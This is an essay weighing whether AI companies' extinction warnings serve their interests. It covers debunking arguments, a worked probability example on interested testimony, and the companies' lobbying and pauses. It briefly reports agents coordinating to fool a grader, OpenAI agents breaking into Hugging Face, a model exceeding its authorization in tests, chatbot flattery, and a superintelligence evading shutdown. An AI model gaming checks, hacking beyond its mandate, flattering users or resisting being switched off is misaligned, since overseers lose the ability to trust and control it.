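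El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed "autonomous strategic awareness" in AI. Eight months later, hundreds of agents coordinated to fool a grader. Newport would object to the word "awareness", but it is hard to deny that the behavior was strategic. El Louadi also took comfort from measured rates of catastrophic failure, which he said had been falling by orders of magnitude. Those rates may still be falling, but a rare failure does more harm when the system that fails can break into other companies' computers.

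He also counts sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as evidence against the warnings, because a flattering machine seems deferential rather than cold. Someone who believes the warnings could cite the same habit as evidence for them. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, as a proxy for helpfulness, and a system that flatters users instead of helping them is pursuing approval rather than what the developers wanted.

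His premise about self-improvement has held up better. Amodei and many other employees of AI companies now say that AI is speeding up work on the next AI, which weakens the claim that machines contribute little to their own development. But these people work for the companies, and faster research under human direction is not yet Good's intelligence explosion. No one has publicly shown a system that keeps redesigning itself without people. El Louadi concedes that his data can't rule out a later acceleration.

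He argues that sixty years without an explosion should make people think one less likely. That would be a good argument if machines had been capable of one all that time. But until the last few years, no computer could write a working program from a plain description. Believers and sceptics alike would have expected nothing to happen before then, so only the years since can count much against the warning.

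El Louadi lists concentrated power among the current risks and rates it the hardest of them to fix. Such power could be an existential catastrophe by Bales's definition if it became extreme and permanent, even if machines always obeyed their owners.

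## Whether a speaker's interests count against a warning

Anyone can check El Louadi's charts without knowing what he stands to gain from them. Most of the critics instead argue from facts about the people who issue the warnings. Believers reply that a claim about machines is true or false regardless of who makes it. Philosophers have disagreed for about ninety years about whether a speaker's interests count against a claim, and their work gives the critics some support, though less than the critics often assume.

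### The genetic fallacy

The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named the genetic fallacy in 1934. The term now usually means rejecting a claim because of where it came from. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters won't elect her otherwise. Her position may still be right, and a position that lost her donations could be wrong even if people admired her courage. So neither Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic nor Sam Altman's job proves whether AI is dangerous.

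The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had a personal reason to separate the history of a theory from its justification. Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* recounts that the Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and that he wrote his book on the distinction in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin.

But the origins of a belief sometimes matter. Yudkowsky argues in *The Genetic Fallacy* that a belief's causes determine whether it is reliable. People who can't work out a chess position themselves trust the move Deep Blue recommends because they know how the program searches for moves. Yudkowsky is a leading voice warning of AI doom, so this concession is useful to critics who want to ask what causes people to believe in it.

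### What a debunking explanation has to show

A debunking argument moves from an explanation of why people hold a belief to a negative verdict on that belief. Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, finds this pattern in disputes about subjects from morality to mathematics. One of the oldest examples comes from the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. The remark has force even if the gods do look like Greeks, because the Greeks would have thought so whether or not it was true. Srinivasan calls this "alethic indifference", meaning that we have no independent reason to think the cause of the belief tends to produce true beliefs on the subject.

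To debunk the warnings, a critic has to show that AI executives would believe in the danger, or at least announce it, even if there were none. Showing that the speakers profit is not enough. An insurance salesman who warns that the river is rising may earn commissions from the warning, but if he is standing on the bank, he believes it because he can see the water.

Srinivasan doubts that even this would be enough to show that a belief isn't knowledge. To decide whether someone formed a belief by a bad method, one has to describe the method, and the description usually isn't neutral. A critic might attribute her feminism to leftist indoctrination, while she would say that she reflected on women's experiences. Similarly, a critic of AI warnings can say that Yudkowsky's readers absorbed their fear from an internet forum, while the readers can say that they followed an argument there. Choosing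 between the two descriptions is hard without deciding whether the argument is any good.

A successful debunking also only removes a reason to believe a claim. Klement distinguishes an unreliable source from an "anti-reliable" one, which is wrong more often than right. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. To infer that a claim is false, we need a source more like the teenagers in Klement's example, who are determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe. Even the philosopher Brian Leiter, who defends Marx and Nietzsche, writes in Leiter Reports' *The Relevance of Motives, or the Hermeneutics of Suspicion* (2003) that a belief with the wrong kind of cause might be true, but that we have reason to be suspicious of it, "nothing more".

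Suspicion of a speaker's interests is most useful against the common argument that so many people wouldn't believe something unless it were true. Klement thinks it is fair to answer that argument with another explanation of the belief, such as wishful thinking or pressure to conform. The 2023 extinction statement is open to this reply because it lists eminent signers but gives no reasons, so it is relevant for a critic to explain the signatures by money or class. But the explanation has to fit the whole list, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that many of the signers don't share the executives' possible interests. Such an explanation also doesn't answer the reasons Bostrom gives in his book.

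### Calling the warnings ideology

Critics who call the warnings "ideology" may be claiming more than they realize. Leiter (2025) argues in *How Are Ideologies False?* that for Marx, an ideology contains central beliefs that are false and is against the interests of the people who accept it. In one of Marx's main cases, a class presents its own interest as everybody's. During the French Revolution, for example, the bourgeoisie persuaded peasants and urban workers to fight for property rights and formal freedoms that made little difference to people without property.

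If superintelligence would kill everyone, preventing it would be in a dock worker's interest as much as a shareholder's. So a critic who uses the word in this sense has to show that the danger isn't real or that the proposed remedy helps only some people, and can't show either just by pointing to profits. Leiter mentions the skeptics who said that Covid vaccines served the drug companies. The companies may well have made money, but the vaccines also greatly reduced deaths.

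The claim that the warnings protect the powerful doesn't have this problem. Srinivasan describes a tradition of thinkers, including Nietzsche and Foucault, who ask what an idea does and whose power it entrenches, and mostly leave aside whether it is true. The historian Samuel Moyn argues, for example, that talk of human rights has helped to legitimize Western intervention and left room for enormous inequality. Someone can agree with him and still oppose torture, just as someone can think that talk of extinction strengthens a few companies and still want governments to prevent extinction.

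### Testimony and argument

An engineer who says "I build these systems and they frighten me" is giving testimony. He is asking people to trust him, so his interests bear on how much trust he deserves. Nick Bostrom's paperclip example, by contrast, is an argument whose steps anyone can follow without trusting him.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, compares a famous geologist with a fourteen-year-old delinquent. If each only asserts something surprising about rocks, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But if both present equally good technical cases and the references check out, the geologist's reputation adds very little. In probability notation, P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument), which means that once the argument is known, the expert's endorsement doesn't change the probability that the claim is true. The same should go for a speaker's shares in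 an AI company, once the listener has checked the argument.

This works only for a listener who can follow the argument, and even then Yudkowsky doesn't think authority ever becomes entirely irrelevant. An expert is more likely to know about contrary evidence that the argument leaves out, though an expert with a stake in the conclusion may have a reason to leave it out. In a comment under the post, he exempts global warming from his advice because there are so many observations that a layperson who tries to check them all will do even worse than one who tries to pick the right authority. In the AI debate, the paperclip reasoning fits in a paragraph, but few people can judge thousands of pages of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

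For such cases, Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five things a layperson can use to choose between rival experts:

- the arguments they give
- how many other experts agree with them
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A listener can learn something from experts' arguments even without fully understanding them. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never rebuts any in return, that is some sign that the first knows more, although a polished debater can fake it.

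Expert agreement and track records offer little help in judging warnings of AI extinction. Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. This lack of evidence may be why people talk so much about speakers' interests, which are easier to find out about than how a superintelligent machine would behave.

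### An example with invented numbers

The more often a speaker would raise a false alarm, the more their interest weakens their testimony.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 new technologies are seriously dangerous, so any one of them has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A speaker who gains from alarm warns about 90% of the dangerous technologies and 60% of the harmless ones. His 630 warnings include 90 correct ones and 540 false ones, so hearing one raises the chance that a technology is dangerous from 10% to about 14%.

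Suppose 100 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, and a disinterested speaker warns about a technology with probability 0.9 if it is dangerous and 0.1 if it isn't. On average, she warns about 90 dangerous technologies and 90 harmless ones. Half of her warnings are correct, so hearing one raises the probability that a technology is dangerous from 10% to 50%.

The two speakers are equally good at spotting real danger and differ only in their false alarms. What matters is the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for him and 9 for her. Other speakers give other results:

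| Speaker | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it isn't | 10% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Has no stake | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Has no stake and knows little | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12% |
| Would lose by warning | 0.5 | 0.02 | 74% |
| Tends to hide real danger | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5% |

A warning from someone with a stake in AI is nearly worthless as evidence of danger, but it still isn't evidence of safety. A warning from an outsider who knows little is worth even less. This matters because the people with the biggest stakes in AI are often those who have seen the unreleased models.

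Only the last speaker's warning should reassure anyone. A critic could argue that AI executives are like him, because an executive who thought his product might kill people would keep quiet, as tobacco and oil executives did. Swoboda and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. They note that executives in those industries typically played risks down, so self-interest doesn't usually produce warnings. If that is right, 0.6 is too high a false-alarm rate for an AI executive, and at 0.2 his warning would raise a 10% estimate of the danger to about 33%. The choice between these rates depends on what AI companies gain from alarm.

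Additional warnings add less evidence when the speakers share an interest. If ten interested speakers judged the danger separately, their warnings together would raise its probability from 10% to about 87%. But if one shared interest leads all ten to speak whenever any of them does, the other nine add nothing, and the probability stays at 14%. Goldman therefore warned laypeople against simply counting experts. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea but thinks the general principle behind Goldman's argument is false. The principle does seem too strong, because someone who would have dissented from a bad argument adds some evidence by not dissenting. The thousand or more AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter provide more evidence than one witness would, but much less than a thousand independent witnesses would.

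### People who gain by denying the danger

The same arithmetic applies to an investor who wants fewer rules and so has the opposite interest. Suppose he would call AI safe with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.6 if it isn't. If the chance of danger starts at 10%, his calling AI safe lowers it only to about 7%. A disinterested speaker who would call AI safe with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.1 if it isn't would lower it to about 1%.

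That discount applies to the investor Marc Andreessen, to LeCun's reassurances while he worked for Meta, and to those of Nick Clegg, who dismissed much of the talk about future AI as speculation when he was Meta's president of global affairs. A critic who distrusts Amodei's warnings because he runs Anthropic can't cite Clegg as a neutral source.

Having money in AI can't by itself explain Eric Schmidt's views on whether it threatens humanity, because he has taken both sides. In 2016, while still at Google's parent company, he asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. By 2023, according to Swoboda and colleagues, he was calling AI an existential risk, although he was mostly worried about malicious users.

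Some critics have a professional stake instead. Researchers who study biased algorithms or surveillance compete for grants, jobs and newspaper space with researchers who study extinction. Timnit Gebru questioned in 2023 whether people who had praised AI's potential and then warned of its dangers deserved to be believed, and her own field gains if audiences share her doubts. But her stake is much smaller than an investor's. Melanie Mitchell has called the extinction claim "very unlikely and speculative", and her stated reason is that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Readers can weigh that reason against the paperclip example without considering her interests.

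Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, raise a similar problem for critics of ideology, asking how a critic who lives in a society full of ideology can know that she has escaped it. They suggest studying people who saw past the ideology of their time, such as the first British abolitionists. They note that these people tended to be privileged, because privilege helped them withstand the consequences of dissent. Wealth can give people a reason to mislead others, but it can also free them to say unwelcome things, as Hinton was able to do when he left Google.

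In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what laypeople should do when all the experts may be biased, and suspects that this is usually their situation. On AI, the sensible response is to discount testimony from both sides and spend more time on the arguments.

### Checking the arguments against extinction

Swoboda and colleagues assess three popular arguments against worrying about extinction. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so their verdicts also deserve less weight. But they number the premises, and readers can test each one. The first argument, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, depends mostly on evidence about politics and the press. The other two are about the danger itself.

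According to one argument, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness or malice, and since there are good reasons to reduce those failings anyway, there is little need to study machine takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply with the case of separate research groups that each behave responsibly but make discoveries that are dangerous in combination. A defender can call this lack of coordination a failing too. But if every disaster counts as a human failing, the argument no longer helps identify which failings to fix. Identifying them would probably require studying how a takeover might happen.

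The other argument holds that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is "don't build one". Others add that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, and that people could refuse it weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues agree that such checkpoints matter, and treat the pause letter as an attempt to use one. They doubt that checkpoints would work after someone has built a superintelligence, because it could manipulate people, make money on financial markets and find resources without human help.

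Much of that reply follows from the definition of superintelligence, since a machine far better than people at persuasion and planning will be hard to switch off. The reply is a fair answer to someone who accepts that such a machine will exist but expects to be able to switch it off. It doesn't show that anyone can build one, or that the first dangerous systems won't be much weaker and easier to stop.

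## Whether the companies that warn stand to gain

How much to discount an AI executive's warning depends partly on what his company gains from alarm. Critics on the left usually say frightening claims sell the product, while critics on the right say frightened legislators pass rules that keep out competitors. Both versions of the motive claim can be partly tested, because companies leave a record of the laws they supported and the money they gave up.

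### Fear as advertising

Brian Merchant made the best-known case for the first version in a Los Angeles Times column, *Afraid of AI?* (2023), published the week of the pause letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just called himself "a little bit scared" of the product he was selling. Merchant argued that Altman kept telling the public about his worries because doomsaying served OpenAI's marketing strategy.

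Merchant thought the warnings attracted both ordinary users, who want to try a service that might unravel the world, and businesses. He considered businesses more important because he expected OpenAI to earn most of its money from them rather than from people paying $20 a month. A manager who believes that AI is about to upend their industry will want it before competitors have it. Merchant took this point from the historian David Noble, who found that managers' fear of missing out drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s, whether or not the machines turned out to be worth buying.

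Merchant also thought OpenAI's conduct didn't match its fears. He argued that a company seriously worried about a tool wouldn't attach it to a search engine that billions of people can use. Altman replied that OpenAI should release the technology early and make its mistakes while the stakes were fairly low. Merchant answered that this meant trusting a company that was trying to reach $1 billion in revenue the following year.

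Much of his evidence, though, concerns jobs and not extinction. For example, he cites a paper in which OpenAI and University of Pennsylvania researchers estimated that about 19 percent of jobs had at least half of their tasks exposed to language models. An employer who reads that may well buy a language model, since it might do half of a clerk's work. He is less likely to buy it because it might kill people. The extinction warning could still help sales by making the product sound immensely powerful, but most software companies promote their products' power without mentioning deaths.

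Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* applies the argument to 2026. It says companies advertise AI by telling people it will take their jobs because the pitch is meant for investors, the government and the people who buy business software. It also describes a change of tone at OpenAI. After someone allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, the company's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, called some of the talk about AI irresponsible and said the industry had to explain why AI would be good for people. Gizmodo concludes that the executives were doomers for as long as it was convenient. That may be right, but such an attack would make most companies rethink how they talk, even if they had believed their warnings.

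The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the marketing argument part of a wider attack on AI hype in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They think people who fear AI and people who promote it both credit it with far more power than it has. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the claim that these systems can do serious damage by hacking is no longer unsubstantiated. Claims about extinction still go far beyond that break-in.

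Grba (2025) argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* that the study of existential risk attracted money from the tech sector, and that institutes close to the industry help it spread speculation about what AI will become. A researcher can believe everything she writes, but donors' preferences still decide whether she or someone who studies a less dramatic danger gets the money to continue.

Hagen Blix, a left-wing critic of the warnings, thinks the marketing argument can go too far. On the Convergence Magazine podcast *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*, he said he had "absolutely no doubt" that Bender and Hanna were right and that much of the talk was "a weird form of advertising". But he said that when critics call something hype, people tend to hear that it is *just* hype.

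Blix's example was the US State Department, which was using a language model to scan foreign students' social media posts for speech about Palestine. The model makes mistakes, and might flag a post about Ukraine. Blix thinks the department would lose nothing if a critic proved that the model doesn't work as advertised, because the department wants to frighten students and deport people, and it can do both anyway. The mistakes even help, because a student who has no idea which words could get her visa revoked will say much less than one who knows exactly what to avoid. Blix worries that critics who spend their time debunking advertisements overlook what the people who sell and use AI are trying to do with it.

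His caution also applies to the extinction warnings. A system can be much less capable than its maker advertises and still do great harm.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The right's version comes from economics. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that laws stopping stores from selling liquor on Sundays benefited both Baptists, who wanted people sober, and bootleggers, who wanted a day without legal competition.

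The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, with Prohibition as his example. His Baptists sincerely think AI could end the world: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from startups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. He points to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and the same banks are now much larger.

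A month later he said on a podcast that big companies wanted a barrier so high that anyone in the AI business would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people". When Fortune (2023) asked which companies he meant, a spokesperson for his firm, a16z, declined to give examples.

Andreessen also says that anyone paid a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. The scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence. He found a project by researchers who already worked at Stanford and had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. If receiving a salary is enough to make someone a bootlegger, then so is running a venture capital fund, and Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in startups that do better when there are few rules.

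To his credit, Andreessen says that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and he goes on to discuss the extinction argument itself. He calls it a category error because AI is mathematics and code, isn't alive, and will no more decide to kill you than your toaster will. This answers the fear of a machine that hates people, but not the paperclip argument, in which a machine could kill everyone without hating anyone, just by being very good at making paperclips.

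On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked the attack, called it "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes the dispute as part of a growing rift in Silicon Valley.

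Merchant and Andreessen agree that AI companies profit from fear, but they want opposite responses. Merchant sees the fear as advertising, so he wants the public to look past it and deal with what the companies are already doing, such as training models on artists' work without permission. That usually means more rules. Andreessen sees the fear as a way of getting rules that protect the biggest companies, so he wants as few rules as possible. He would let companies build AI as fast as they can, provided that the government doesn't shield any of them from competition. A legislator therefore can't decide whether to pass a bill based only on the claim that the warnings are self-serving.

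The two versions also predict different behavior. A company that uses fear as advertising should sound the alarm in public and oppose laws that restrict it. A company that uses fear to shut out competitors should support such laws if they hurt smaller rivals more. A sincere company should sometimes accept a law that hurts it more than anyone else, although it might oppose one it thought badly written. The advice Andreessen himself gives, to watch what the warners do and ignore what they say, seems fair.

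### OpenAI and the European AI Act

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licenses. Five weeks later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that OpenAI had worked to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

The Act reserves its strictest duties for AI it classes as "high risk". In September 2022 OpenAI told European officials in a seven-page paper, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." Microsoft, its largest investor, and Google had lobbied along the same lines, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). They wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use, not on the often larger companies that build general models. If a small firm paid for access to GPT-3 and used it to screen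 job applicants, most of the duties would fall on that firm.

The draft that European legislators approved in 2023 favored OpenAI. It didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave the makers of powerful "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, and OpenAI had encouraged the legislators to create that category, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*. Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights read the paper and concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for", the International Business Times reported. She thought it showed how big tech companies hide their financial interest in weaker rules behind talk of AI's usefulness and public benefit.

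She complains that OpenAI talked about benefits. So in the clearest known case of an AI company getting the law it wanted, the company argued that its product was useful and not especially dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks describes.

OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft had changed a great deal since then, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*. The dates help OpenAI's case a little. It sent the paper before it had released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, and the paper was about GPT-3, which hardly anyone thought could end the world. A company might sincerely want light rules for GPT-3 and strict ones for later models. OpenAI soon had a chance to support such strict rules in California.

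### California's first bill

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. It would have applied to advanced models that cost more than $100 million to develop, which few startups could afford. Developers would have had to make sure they could shut a model down, take "reasonable care" that it didn't cause a catastrophe, and file a statement of compliance with the state's attorney general. Companies that didn't comply could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*.

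SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic risks and was aimed at the companies whose heads had signed the 2023 extinction statement. If the signers had wanted a rule that only rich companies could afford to obey, this bill was a decent candidate. But on 21 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose it. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should make the rules. Wiener answered that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto. Many startups and venture capitalists also opposed the bill.

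Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wrote to Newsom that day. He said the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Anthropic had helped to shape the amendments, which, as Fortune (2024) noted, removed the plan for a state body to oversee AI models. The company still worried about overly broad enforcement and too much reporting. Amodei later told KQED that the field was moving so fast that the precise tests the bill required would soon have been outdated.

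Newsom vetoed the bill. OpenAI had behaved as Merchant would predict, warning of catastrophe and then opposing a bill meant to prevent it. Its preference for federal rules may have been genuine, but none were on the way. Anthropic's letter is harder to interpret, because the company supported a bill that would have bound it, but only after the bill had become less demanding.

### The laws that spare small companies

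Wiener tried again in 2025 with Senate Bill 53. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish their safety protocols, and it protects their employees who report dangers. The version described in eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* set penalties of up to $10 million for the worst repeat offenders. Anthropic endorsed the bill, arguing that AI needs rules and that thoughtful ones now are better than hasty ones later. According to The Decoder, no other major AI company openly backed it, and OpenAI reportedly tried to pressure the bill's supporters with legal threats.

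In October 2025, Sacks attacked Anthropic mainly for supporting this bill. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the bill's revenue threshold and had no reason to hurt startups, which were among its most important customers. He also defended Anthropic's opposition to a federal proposal that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with a national law. The Senate had rejected that proposal 99 to 1.

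The threshold is a good answer to the charge as Sacks made it, because a rule that exempts companies below $500 million can't add much to their paperwork. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute that such laws spare them. They may be right, since a startup might hope to outgrow the exemption, or might rent its model from Anthropic and end up paying part of Anthropic's compliance costs, though Anthropic would have to pay those costs first.

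A more reasonable suspicion is that SB 53 placed little burden on Anthropic. The company already published its own safety policy, so the law mostly made competitors do what Anthropic was already doing. Even a $10 million penalty would have been about half a day's revenue at the $7 billion annual rate Amodei gave in his statement. On this reading, Anthropic stood to gain on OpenAI, Google and Meta, not on startups. Amodei has been fairly open about caring how the bill looked. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that he didn't want Anthropic to stifle competition or even be accused of it.

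| Law or proposal | What the companies did | Who would carry the burden |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OpenAI asked for lighter duties on model builders | Under OpenAI's proposal, mostly businesses that put AI to risky uses |
| California SB 1047 | OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic cautiously supported the amended bill | Developers of models costing over $100 million |
| Ten-year block on state AI laws | Anthropic opposed it | Nobody in the industry, since it would have removed burdens |
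| California SB 53 | Anthropic supported it; no other major AI company openly did | Companies with revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Amodei cites it as a law that spares small companies | Companies with revenue above $500 million |

The bootlegger story requires rules that burden mainly startups, and none of the three state bills does that. The story might fit a federal licensing agency better, and by August 2026 the debate had turned to one. Sacks warned that a "DMV for AI" would keep models in long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). A queue is the kind of barrier Andreessen had in mind, because a rich company has the money to wait. Anthropic's support for a disclosure law like SB 53 is little evidence of what it would want from such an agency.

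Sacks made his "DMV" remark after Amodei defended Anthropic's approach in a post on X. Amodei argued that whether regulation leads to capture depends on what it contains, and that Anthropic tried to design its proposals to slow the leading AI companies and help smaller ones compete. He also conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing, and that open models only partly solve this.

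Kahn sided with Amodei and compared AI companies to restaurants. Big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules. This is a good reply to the claim that all regulation destroys competition. It is less reassuring about AI in particular, because competing in AI can take $100 million, far more than opening a restaurant.

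The August quarrel also exposed a disagreement among the critics. The investor Gavin Baker, whose podcast remarks had started it, complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centers. Amodei blamed a "crisis of trust" and the industry's failure to deliver the promised benefits. If Baker is right, the warnings are bad advertising for the industry. Merchant could answer that the advertising is aimed at corporate customers, not voters. Sacks could answer that Anthropic doesn't mind harm to the industry if its competitors suffer more. Either answer is possible, but a theory in which the warnings serve Anthropic whether people love AI or hate it is hard to test.

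### Campaign money

Companies also try to influence who writes the laws. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* repeats the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers as the reason the firm built its own political program. In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political committee, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports AI safeguards.

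These are sums that donors promised or gave, and each side's final spending may differ. But most of the industry's money was committed to opposing the kind of rules that Sacks accused the industry of wanting. Brockman's position is awkward for anyone who takes the warnings at face value, because he joined Altman in proposing limits on superintelligence in November 2026. He may see no conflict between supporting national limits and opposing a patchwork of state laws. A critic will notice that he opposed actual state laws, while the limits are so far only a proposal.

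Anthropic's $20 million is also weak evidence about its motives, because the money went toward electing people who would pass laws the company already liked.

### Pauses, pledges and revenue

Lobbying is cheap for companies of this size. Stopping work is more expensive, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did some of that in 2026.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer while it added safeguards. According to Kahn, it acted partly because of the attack and partly because an unreleased model, Astra, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety rules. In September OpenAI shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorized to do in internal tests, Reuters reported. Anthropic says it paused some of its riskier training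 environments for several weeks that summer.

The two-week pause is limited evidence of sincerity, because a company whose software has just broken into another company would probably stop for a while whatever it thought about extinction, if only on its lawyers' advice. Still, two weeks is a long time in this industry, and competitors could use it to catch up. The shelved release is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI gave up sales it had been counting on. But customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back.

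Anthropic has lost business over its principles at least once. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year, $200 million agreement. According to Gizmodo, the Pentagon later blacklisted the company because Amodei refused to drop the terms that forbid using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company that cared only about revenue would have given in. But the dispute was about what governments might do with AI, so it is only indirect evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings about AI itself. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, which Amodei says has cost it significant revenue. That policy and the chip export limits he supports would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

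A company that keeps calling its products dangerous may also lose money if a government agrees and restricts them. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, though it isn't clear that Anthropic's own statements had anything to do with it.

But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough for the models it was building. Semafor reported at the time that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is probably the worst item in Anthropic's record. The old pledge mattered because it applied even when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it while its business was growing very fast.

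By August, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May and more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it listed its shares in November. Amodei may well believe that a careful company has to keep up with careless ones. But this reasoning would justify almost any profitable decision, so we can't judge from the company's profitable decisions whether he believes it.

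The revenue growth doesn't show that fear sells, either. Kahn attributes it partly to demand for Anthropic's coding tools, and programmers can see whether the code works. Nvidia became rich selling AI chips, though its head, Jensen Huang, didn't sign the extinction statement. Researchers could better test Merchant's theory by asking corporate buyers what persuaded them, or by showing some buyers a frightening pitch and others a neutral one and comparing their orders.

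### How critics read the September essay

When Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, several of his critics saw it as part of this record. Karpf and Trent, for instance, both thought that its proposals served Anthropic. Sacks had stated the right's objection a month earlier, when he wrote that Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize."

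Some of the three proposals deserve less suspicion than others. Giving outside evaluators employee-like access would require every leading company to give up some secrecy, and Anthropic committed to it before any other company had agreed to. This counts slightly in Anthropic's favor, although a company about to sell shares to the public also has reason to look responsible.

Limits on the pace of progress resemble Andreessen's cartel more than the other proposals do. When the leading companies in an ordinary industry agree to slow down together, competition authorities take an interest, because the companies save money and their customers lose out. Whether the limits would protect Anthropic from newcomers depends on which companies they bind. Suppose Anthropic is a year ahead of a smaller rival. If the limits apply only to the most advanced models and halve Anthropic's speed for a year, while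 the rival continues at full speed, the lead shrinks to six months. If the limits slow both equally, or if the rival needs permission before it can catch up, Anthropic keeps its lead. Karpf's judgment that every proposal benefits Anthropic is therefore premature for this one, at least until its details are specified.

Altman's prompt agreement is consistent with either a cartel or a sincere wish to stop a dangerous race, since both require rivals to agree with each other. The White House Accord, which the companies signed later that month, gives the cartel explanation some support because it lets them settle the standards among themselves.

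### What the record says about motive

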